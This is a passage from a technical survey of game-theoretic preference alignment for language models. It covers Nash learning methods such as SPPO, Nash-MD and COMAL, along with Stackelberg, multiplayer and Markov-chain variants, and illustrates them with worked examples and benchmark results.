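Two early methods depend on this result. In Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the reward for each response is its win rate against the policy's own responses. A method with almost the same name, self-play preference optimisation for language models (SPPO), turns the update into a regression. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training then minimises

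$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

If $\eta = 10$ and a response wins 70% of its comparisons, the target log-ratio is 2, so the response's probability should rise about sevenfold. The average policy needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ updates to come within a duality gap of $\delta$ from equilibrium. The duality gap is twice the best opponent's margin over 50%, so a gap of 0.05 means that the best opponent wins 52.5% of the time.

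To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to store every intermediate model and pick one at random for each prompt. In practice, developers release the last model, which the theorem doesn't cover. They need last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy reaches the target. Cai and colleagues prove that a general procedure can turn the averages of one learning process into the final policies of another, but they study games with a fixed list of moves and train no language models.

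### Nash-MD and its mixed opponent

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, gets the last policy to converge by changing the opponent. ("MD" stands for mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the self-play update above.) Each update has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$.
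2. Estimate how often each response beats this mixture.
3. Update from the mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$.

The mixture changes more slowly than the policy and always keeps some of the reference policy's behaviour, so the policy trains against a more stable target. Using the mixture also requires only two models in memory.

Munos and colleagues prove that each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the target by at most $1-\eta\beta$ and adds at most $2\eta^2$. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the distance after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes exact win rates and a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

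The target is the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. In the three-group example at $\beta = 0.1$, an opponent that always answers A beats the equilibrium policy 52.5% of the time, so even perfect convergence doesn't guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent.

For language models, the mixing weight becomes a separate setting. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it always plays against the initial model. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the results. The model trained with a weight of one eighth beat each of the 13 others, including a standard RLHF model, which it beat 59.8% of the time. The model trained by pure self-play beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time, and the one trained only against the initial model did so 14.8% of the time. These results support the mixed opponent over the two extremes,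 but they are weaker evidence against RLHF because, as the team acknowledges, the methods used different learned models and were not tuned separately.

### Converging without a permanent penalty

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) also aims for the penalised equilibrium. It trains on pairs of fresh responses with a squared loss similar to IPO's, so it doesn't have to estimate a win rate for each response. The penalty is always relative to the original model.

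Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, remove the lasting effect of the penalty by updating the reference policy. Their algorithm solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. A full round therefore ends at a policy that satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the self-play update with one change. The win rates on the right are now measured against the new policy instead of the old one, and repeating the earlier calculation reverses the sign of the last term:

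$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t).$$

In the three-group example with $\beta = 0.1$, which corresponds to $\eta = 10$ in the table, the first round gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The third round gives 57%, 20% and 23%, and the sixth gives 50%, 18% and 32%. The best opponent beats the sixth-round policy only 50.6% of the time. The policy still circles the equilibrium but gets closer with every round. In a similar test with a cycle of 90%, 90% and 80% majorities, COMAL converged, while iterated DPO, iterated IPO and SPPO spiralled outwards and INPO stopped at the penalised equilibrium.

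Other methods change how the policy anticipates its opponent. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to update the original policy. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest win rates twice, as a forecast of the next ones. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the optimistic method and compares its guarantees with those of earlier algorithms.

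| Method | Which policy converges | Updates needed for a gap of $\delta$ | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | About $1/\delta^2$ | The last policy can circle |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Last | About $1/\delta^2$ | The proof requires exact solutions to a series of penalised games |
| EGPO | Last | About $1/\delta$ | Any fixed penalty leaves a gap |
| COMAL | Last | About $1/\delta^2$, with a small penalty | The exact result assumes an equilibrium that uses every response |
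| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | About $\log(1/\delta)$, after a warm-up | Same assumption as COMAL |

The assumption in the last two rows is restrictive, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including gibberish, while an equilibrium gives none to responses outside the Smith set. The assumption fails even in the simplest case, where one response is a Condorcet winner and every other response gets zero probability. COMAL's distance to the equilibrium still can't increase in these cases, since the inequality above doesn't depend on the assumption, but the convergence theorem no longer applies as stated.

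The optimistic method's warm-up can also be long. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' bound on its length grows with the sixth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, though they expect that a better proof would improve the bound. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no single rate holds for every game. In simulations with 10 or 100 responses, the optimistic method came closest to equilibrium. SPPO and magnetic preference optimisation must solve a smaller training problem at every update, and they failed to converge when given ten gradient steps per problem. Chen, Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try their method on a language model.

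Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems cover only much smaller steps than real training uses. COMAL can use INPO to solve each penalised game, and the guarantee for this kind of solver requires a step size $\eta \le \beta/(\beta^2 + 0.5)$, or about 0.2 when $\beta = 0.1$. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained one of their language models with $\eta = 500$ and $\beta$ at about 0.0007, which puts the limit at 0.0013. Training almost certainly stopped long before the network reached the targets that such a large step implies.

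### When developers repeat IPO

Many teams that aren't trying to solve a game still train in rounds, using responses from the latest model to build the next dataset. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when IPO is repeated this way. Their two settings are $\alpha$, how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round), and $\lambda$, the share of compared responses that come from the latest policy rather than a fixed source.

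They analyse a symmetrical cycle in which each majority is $\tfrac12 + a$. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the policy oscillates without converging if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

If developers replace the reference policy every round and use any fresh responses, the policy always oscillates. With a fixed reference policy, entirely fresh responses and 70% majorities, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.115. If the reference mostly follows the policy, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold rises to about 0.265. Chen, He and colleagues find similar behaviour for repeated DPO.

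They also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\| < 1.$$

Here $P$ is the table of preference probabilities, and the double bars denote its distance from a table in which every pair is split evenly. For the three-group example, this distance is 0.308. Training with a fixed reference policy and entirely fresh responses therefore converges whenever $\beta$ is above 0.154, and halving the share of fresh responses lowers this threshold to 0.077.

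The suggested fixes, which follow from the formula, are to strengthen the penalty, mix in older responses, or keep the reference policy closer to a fixed model. But all three also change where training ends up. With a fixed reference policy and only fresh responses, repeated IPO settles at the penalised Nash equilibrium. With older responses mixed in, it settles on the best reply to a blend of itself and the old data, which is partway back to ordinary IPO. When all responses are fresh, a reference policy that follows the latest policy halfway has the same resting point as a fixed reference with half the penalty, so anchoring the reference more firmly moves that point away from the unpenalised equilibrium.

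To see how often oscillation happens, Chen, He and colleagues built tables of preferences among four responses from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. For each pair of responses, they picked a rated quality at random. This produced 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent ranking. On the cyclic tables, the policy swung more widely as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, though how much varied a lot between tables. On the consistent tables, the same increases pushed the policy toward giving a single response every time. These experiments did not involve training a language model. Because the qualities were chosen at random, the number of cyclic tables can't be used to estimate how often real preferences form cycles.

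### Do the gains come from the equilibrium?

In the largest test of COMAL, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, for 18 rounds each on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the current policy generated five responses per prompt, and an automated judge picked the best and the worst for training. The same judge then compared the finished models on prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

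| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, Llama | COMAL's win rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO, one round | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterated IPO | 60.3% | 56.9% |

These win rates can't be due to better handling of cycles, because the judge is incapable of producing one. It averages the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with equal weight. It therefore prefers $y$ to $y'$ when

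$$\sigma\big(r_1(y)-r_1(y')\big) + \sigma\big(r_2(y)-r_2(y')\big) > 1.$$

Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(v)$ exceeds 1 exactly when $u + v$ is positive, the judge always prefers the response with the higher total $r_1 + r_2$. This gives a consistent ranking, even though the judge does not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the unpenalised equilibrium is the top-ranked response. Ordinary reward training on $r_1 + r_2$ would have the same target, but none of the baselines included it.

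Much of the improvement over DPO seems to come from training on fresh responses. Iterated IPO has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, yet with Llama it beat one-round DPO 78.6% of the time, as often as COMAL did. COMAL's lead over iterated IPO is harder to interpret for Llama, because COMAL used a weak penalty at first and a strong one later, while the baselines kept theirs fixed. With Qwen, all the iterative methods used the same penalty setting, so COMAL's 56.9% win rate over iterated IPO is a cleaner comparison.

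That lead mostly disappears with a different judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4 compares each model with a fixed opponent, iterated IPO scored 43.8% to COMAL's 41.3% with Llama, and 64.5% to 63.0% with Qwen. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, COMAL was ahead by 2.9 points with Llama and behind by 0.7 with Qwen. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that they tested iterated IPO at its best stage and COMAL at its last, and that a fixed opponent doesn't match COMAL's goal. But their main comparison doesn't directly test that goal either, because it includes only models from other training methods, not one trained specifically to beat COMAL.

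In experiments with preference models that can represent cycles, the problem is answer length. Zhang and colleagues used their embedding to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which also acted as the judge. After three rounds of SPPO with small preference models, the win rate was 45.6% with the embedding and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry. However, the embedding also led to longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, the win rate was 36.1% with the embedding and 40.0% with Bradley-Terry. The embedding had the lower corrected win rate in every second- and third-round comparison, for both sizes of preference model and both training methods.

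Huang and colleagues' hybrid did better on the corrected measure. Gemma-2-9B-it trained with it had a win rate of 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. In round $t$, they multiply the preference model's ranking term by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and its cyclic term by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$, so the cyclic term has no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third. The comparison changes both the preference model and the schedule, and in the early rounds it depends mainly on the ranking term.

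Sampling fresh responses from the current model won't show the judge a good answer if the model almost never writes one. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, their bound implies that INPO would fail at least half the time even with nine billion samples. They propose also drawing responses from a second policy, chosen to explore parts of the game that the data cover poorly. A practical version of this method improved on the RLHF and Nash baselines they tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This suggests that the choice of responses to compare can matter as much as the update rule.

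### Choosing a response after training

One can also compute an equilibrium without training the policy. For each prompt, Hosseini and colleagues draw a set of responses, use a preference model to compare every pair, solve for the equilibrium of that small game, and sample a response from the resulting distribution. With a few dozen responses, a standard solver can find the equilibrium exactly, so circling isn't a problem.

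They tested this method, called Best-of-Nash, with the same Llama 3 model they had used to count Condorcet winners, again drawing 64 responses per prompt. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each chosen response with the reference answer in both orders. If its two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a draw, worth half a win.

| Dataset | Single response | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|
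| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On summaries, this roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the same model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so its margin of error is up to about ten percentage points. Most of the gains over a single response are too large to be due to chance, but any sensible rule for choosing among 64 responses would give similar gains. Picking the response with the highest Borda score, for instance, did almost as well.

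Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the preference model's error and $C$ is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response the base model can produce. For a real language model $C$ is very large, so the bound guarantees little. They also show that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case. In practice, the method can't choose a good response that the base model never writes, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

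### From research models to released ones

Most of the language models trained in the 2025 and 2026 experiments above had seven to nine billion parameters, and AI systems did all the judging. The experiments show that developers could add a Nash objective to an existing training process using a moderate amount of computation. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues report that a COMAL run took about 100 hours on eight graphics processors, roughly as long as the other iterative methods. The experiments don't show whether any company uses such an objective in a released model.

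The conditions for oscillation are closer to current practice. Chen, He and colleagues note that training on a model's own responses is increasingly common, and that widely used open-source software such as Hugging Face's TRL library supports updating the reference policy during training. A developer who does both with a weak penalty is running something close to the self-play update.

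## What changes when the game has different rules?

Nash learning assumes that two policies answer at the same time and that the user gets one response. Four proposals change these rules. Stackelberg learning lets one policy read the other's response before answering. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation adds more opponents. Universal alignment gives the user several responses to choose from. Markov chain from human feedback replaces the game with a random walk among responses.

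### A leader and a follower

In a Stackelberg game, which takes its name from an economist, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. A leader, $\pi$, answers the prompt. A follower, $\omega$, reads the prompt and the leader's response, then writes a replacement. Without KL penalties, the objective is

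$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The follower sees the leader's response and learns to write the reply that people most often prefer to it. The leader learns to give the response that wins most often against the follower's reply. In the three-group example, the follower replies C to A, A to B, and B to C. The leader therefore wins 40% of comparisons when it answers A, 35% when it answers B and 25% when it answers C, so it always answers A.

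The leader picks the response whose worst defeat is the narrowest, a rule voting theorists call minimax. It gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the response it gave. Like Nash learning, the method doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data. But a small shift in opinion can switch the answer entirely. If the groups were 38%, 37% and 25%, the leader would always answer A, and if they were 37%, 38% and 25%, it would always answer B. The Nash policy would move only two percentage points of probability from C to B.

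If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader gives it and the follower repeats it, since no other reply does better than a tie. If there is none, the leader may choose a response that loses to every response in the cycle. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the three-group example, and 45% of each group ranks it first while the other 55% ranks it last. D loses to A, B and C by 55 to 45, which is still narrower than A's 60 to 40 loss to C. The leader therefore always answers D. D is outside the Smith set, and Nash learning without a penalty would never give it.

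With KL penalties on both players, the solution is unique and has a closed form. For a follower with penalty $\beta_F$ and reference policy $\omega_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\omega^*(y'\mid y) \;\propto\; \omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y' \succ y)}{\beta_F}\Big).$$

The leader's policy is then the standard RLHF solution, with the win rate against this follower as the reward. In the three-group example, if both penalties are 0.1 and both reference policies are uniform, the leader gives A 57% of the time, B 32% and C 11%.

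Pásztor and colleagues have in mind a person who asks a question and keeps requesting another answer until satisfied. In the three-group model without penalties, the responses come in the order A, C, B, so everyone sees their favourite within three responses, and the average person needs 1.95. Independent draws from the Nash policy would take 3.4 on average. Offering B second would lower the average further, because someone who has rejected A is more likely to want B than C, by 35 to 25. The follower offers C second because both remaining groups prefer it to A.

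A developer who shows users only the revised answer would get a very different result, because everyone would receive C, the response that the largest number of people rank last.

### Testing the leader and follower

In practice, one network plays both roles. As the leader it receives the user's prompt, and as the follower it also receives the first response and an instruction to improve it. Training gives more weight to the follower's updates so that it adapts faster than the leader. The known convergence guarantee applies only to the average of the policies over training, and it assumes that the training algorithm can adjust every probability separately.

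For their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on prompts from HelpSteer2, whose human ratings cover five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each quality and compared every pair of responses by majority vote of the five rewards. Preferences decided this way can be cyclic, so this experiment tests the methods on cycles, which the largest COMAL test did not. Of the sets of 20 responses to a prompt, 57% contained at least one cycle. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often people's preferences form cycles, because the votes came from learned rewards that predicted held-out ratings only 59% to 78% of the time.

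The same five-way vote judged the finished models. The standard RLHF model was trained with an algorithm named RLOO.

| Model | Against the starting model | Against standard RLHF | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |

The leader and Nash-MD are effectively tied. The follower's responses beat the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons, but using the follower requires generating a second response.

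A model does not reliably improve a response just because it is told to. When the Nash-MD model received the same instruction, the judge preferred its revision to its own first response 49.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the RLHF model. The trained follower could also improve the Nash-MD model's responses, and the judge preferred its revisions 60.0% of the time. This is good evidence that revision needs its own training, though only the follower had been trained to revise, and the same judge was used for that training and for the test.

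Pásztor and colleagues also simulated individual users by scoring several responses on one quality at a time and keeping the one that scored highest. As the number of responses grew, the advantage of RLHF and Nash-MD over the untrained model became negligible, while the leader and follower kept theirs.

A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter AI judge to supply the preferences. The table includes a DPO model that other developers trained from the same Llama model. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit.

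| Model | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

The follower did much better than the starting model on AlpacaEval but worse on IFEval. Most of the loss on IFEval seems to come from the follower's task rather than its training, because the untrained model already dropped to 59.9% when it had to revise an earlier answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be responsible. Their method is ahead of DPO with the correction for length and behind without it. The DPO model learned from stronger models' responses and judgments, so this isn't a controlled comparison of objectives.

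### More opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent is too narrow a test when annotators and criteria vary. In their game, each of $n$ policies competes against all the others. The update they derive raises a policy's average win rate,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j),$$

and the objective adds the usual KL penalty.

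Adding opponents doesn't change the result of this game because, as Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, the two-player Nash policy is still an equilibrium. If every opponent plays that policy, a player's average win rate equals its win rate against the Nash policy, which can't exceed one half. In the three-group example without a penalty, the result is again 50%, 20% and 30%.

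The idealised training rule has the circling problem too. Each player starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and raises the probability of responses that beat those opponents on average. If all the players start out identical, they stay identical, so the geometric mean is the current policy and the rule becomes the ordinary self-play update. Wu and colleagues therefore describe convergence only for the average policy.

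The practical version trains one policy and uses its earlier versions as the opponents. With a squared loss, it minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_j \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - \text{target}\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_{t-j}$ is the policy from $j$ rounds ago and the weights $\lambda_j$ set how much each version counts. If the only earlier version is the original model, this is IPO, and if the sum combines the original and current models, it is INPO. Both responses in a comparison come from the current policy. The earlier versions enter only through the probabilities they assign to those responses, so they work more like a blend of reference policies than like rivals in a contest.

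Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The first two columns are win rates, and MT-Bench is a score out of ten.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

The multiplayer method led on all three and also had slightly higher average scores than the other methods on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It was the only method to score above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where it solved one of 30 problems (3.33%).

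These gains don't come from handling cyclic or varied preferences, because the training labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score. Blending several past versions may simply make training more stable. The judge is also questionable. On Arena-Hard it gave GPT-5 only 41.4%, well below the 9-billion-parameter model, which suggests the score measures something other than answer quality.

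Like Nash learning, the method uses opponents only during training and assumes that the user gets one response from one policy.

### Letting the user choose

Cai and Zheng start from a different kind of product, in which the model writes $k$ responses and the user picks a favourite. Write $\pi^{\otimes k}$ for $k$ independent draws from a policy $\pi$. The policy is robust at level $f(k)$ if, against any model that gives one response,

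$$P\big(\pi^{\otimes k} \succeq \pi'\big) \ge f(k).$$

The left side is the chance that a random user finds at least one of the $k$ responses as good as the rival's. If the rival's response is identical to one of them, that counts as a success for the model. A family of policies, one for each $k$, achieves universal alignment if $f(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

Eventual success is easy, because even a policy that picks responses at random will sooner or later produce everyone's favourite. But that can take about as many draws as there are possible responses. Cai and Zheng prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee in general is

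$$f(k) = \frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

No policy can guarantee more, because users' tastes may be so unpredictable that every response on the screen is equally likely to be their favourite. The rival supplies one of the $k+1$ responses, so it would then win one time in $k+1$, whatever the model does.

A game with $k+1$ players shows that the rate is achievable. Each player gives one response, and its payoff is the chance that a random user prefers that response to all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and no player can do better by switching policies. So $k$ draws from the equilibrium policy satisfy the user at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, whatever the rival gives. This game differs from Wu and colleagues' version in its payoff.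 A player has to beat all its opponents at once, so it gains by offering something they have left out.

### Why repeating the Nash policy falls short

Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Nash learning always gives the majority's choice. Ten draws from that policy are ten copies of the same response, and a rival that gives the other one still wins 49% of the time. For two responses where a share $q$ of people prefer the first, the policy from the $(k+1)$-player game gives them in the ratio

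$$\Big(\frac{q}{1-q}\Big)^{1/k} \;\text{to}\; 1.$$

With two draws and a 51 to 49 split, this is close to an even mix, and the user finds a response at least as good as the rival's about 87% of the time.

The Nash policy loses less from repetition when it already mixes responses, as in the three-group example. Two draws from it satisfy at least 74% of people against any rival response. The policy from the three-player game produces A, B and C about 38%, 34% and 28% of the time, and two draws from it raise the guarantee to 82%. The group that likes B best gains the most, because it sees B within two draws 57% of the time, compared with 36% under the Nash policy.

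The next table shows the share of people in the three-group example who have seen their first choice after one, two or three responses.

| Method | One response | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Nash policy, repeated | 34.5% | 55% | 69% |
| Policy from the three-player game, repeated | 34% | 56% | 71% |
| Leader, then follower | 40% | 65% | 100% |

Independent draws can repeat the same response, whereas the follower takes the previous response as input and produces a different one. But a developer can generate independent draws in parallel from an ordinary model.

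A policy designed for many responses can be a poor choice for a user who sees only one. If 90% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy for $k = 10$ gives the unpopular one about 44% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the $k/(k+1)$ guarantee satisfies at least $\ell/(k+1)$ of users when it gives $\ell \le k$ responses. A policy built for ten responses is therefore guaranteed to satisfy only 9% of users when it gives one. A developer has to know in advance roughly how many responses people will look at.

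The proposal also relies on someone choosing well. Few people want to read nine answers, and Cai and Zheng acknowledge that an automatic selector would make mistakes. The selector, rather than the policy, would then have to predict what each person wants.

How to train the model is less settled than the guarantee. Ordinary self-play is not generally guaranteed to converge in games with more than two players, although averaging past policies still works, as it does with two. Cai and Zheng avoid this problem by having the rival also draw its responses independently from one policy. The result is a two-player game that COMAL can solve while training a single model. They have not yet tested any of this on a language model.

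### A walk among responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose Markov chain from human feedback, or MCHF. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Here each step goes from a response $y$ to a response $y'$ with probability

$$T(y \to y') = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{U(y,\,y')}}{Z(y)},$$

where the utility $U(y,y')$ is larger the more people prefer $y'$ to $y$, and $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the utility is $P(y' \succ y)/\beta$ and the follower's reference policy ignores the leader's response, this is exactly the follower's formula from Stackelberg learning.

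After enough steps, the chance of being at each response stops changing. The resulting distribution, $\mu$, is the stationary distribution, and it satisfies

$$\mu(y') = \sum_y \mu(y)\,T(y \to y').$$

With bounded utilities, there is exactly one such distribution, and the chain reaches it from any starting point. This is the aligned policy. In the three-group example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the steps have these probabilities:

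| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| B | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| C | 28% | 40% | 31% |

Solving for the stationary distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

The speed of convergence depends on how far the utilities are from being additive, meaning that $U(y,y')$ is the sum of one number for $y$ and one for $y'$. Let $s$ be the largest error in the best additive approximation. Each step then multiplies the distance to the stationary distribution by at most

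$$\min\big(1 - e^{-2s},\; s\big).$$

If the utility is the log-odds of preference, the utilities are additive exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and $s$ is then zero. In the three-group example with win probabilities as the utility and $\beta = 1$, $s$ is 1/6, so the distance falls to a sixth or less of its previous value at every step. At $\beta = 0.1$ the utilities are ten times as large, and the formula guarantees only about a 4% reduction per step.

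### When the walk agrees with Nash learning

Koriyama and Liang prove that if MCHF and penalised Nash learning use the same utilities, with $U(y,y') = -U(y',y)$, their policies agree to first order when $s$ is small, meaning the gap between them shrinks faster than $s$. Subtracting one half from every win probability satisfies this condition without changing either policy. Both policies are close to the standard RLHF solution whose reward is a response's average utility against the reference policy, and both add the same correction for the part of the preferences that no scores can represent.

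When the utilities are win probabilities, that reward is the Borda score divided by $\beta$, so RLHF has the same solution as IPO with comparison data from the reference policy. If we run each method step by step from the reference policy, the first step gives roughly this solution and the second adds most of the correction. Koriyama and Liang conclude that two rounds of training may capture most of the benefit when preferences are nearly additive.

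The three-group example shows how far the agreement extends. The figures below are for A, B and C, rounded to whole percentages.

| $\beta$ | MCHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 0.1 | 38%, 34%, 29% | 44%, 32%, 24% |
| 0.01 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 51%, 21%, 28% |

At $\beta = 1$ the two policies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but both have barely moved from the reference policy. They separate as $\beta$ shrinks. The Nash policy approaches the unpenalised equilibrium, while the chain almost always follows the cycle from A to C to B and spends a third of its time at each. This returns the chain to the uniform reference policy, which no longer reflects the size of the majorities.

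A weak penalty can even make the chain avoid a Condorcet winner. If 51% of each group now ranks the fourth response, D, first and 49% ranks it last, D is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning without a penalty would always choose it, as would the Stackelberg leader. At $\beta = 0.01$ with a uniform reference policy, the chain is at D less than once in 10,000 steps. From A, for example, it almost always goes to C, because C beats A by 60 to 40 and D beats A by only 51 to 49. Koriyama and Liang leave the question of which voting principles MCHF satisfies to future work.

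A developer could run the MCHF chain for several steps and show the user only the final response, which is drawn from close to the stationary distribution. Alternatively, the developer could show every step and let the user stop, as in Stackelberg learning. Koriyama and Liang calculate that, in a cycle with three equal groups, a person waiting for their favourite needs three draws from the Nash policy on average, but only two steps of a chain that always moves to the most preferred alternative.

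Either way, the model must be able to write a response that people prefer to the one it was given. Koriyama and Liang assume this ability in their theory and have not yet built it into a language model. The chain also starts from the reference policy, so a user who accepts the first response gets an answer that preference training has not changed.

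## Can training learn what different groups want instead of the average?

The objectives described so far all start from the preference probability, which averages over the whole population. Some researchers have instead tried to learn how people differ, by predicting a range of scores for each response, fitting a separate reward to each group, or training several reward models that disagree as often as people do. A developer who learns these differences still has to decide what to do about them, and that decision largely determines how the model behaves.

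### Disagreement and error

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report how often annotators side with the majority in three datasets where several people judged each pair. The last column below shows what the figure would be if every annotator tossed a coin.

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average share siding with the majority | Share with coin tosses |
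|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | About 72% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 | 84% | About 65% |

Annotators who chose by coin toss would score well over 50%, because a small group usually has a majority by chance. The MultiPref figure is even lower than this chance level, probably because of how the researchers selected pairs or counted ties. Only the summaries show clear agreement on this measure.

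Some disagreement comes from how people use rating scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on experts who judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by scoring from 1 to 5. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two experts could rank everything the same way and still give very different scores. Individual experts agreed more with the group's ranking when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87), but they also differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to about a quarter of the time.

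Anonymous choices don't show whether people waver or have fixed but opposite preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that nobody has a preference but the software requires them to pick.

Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

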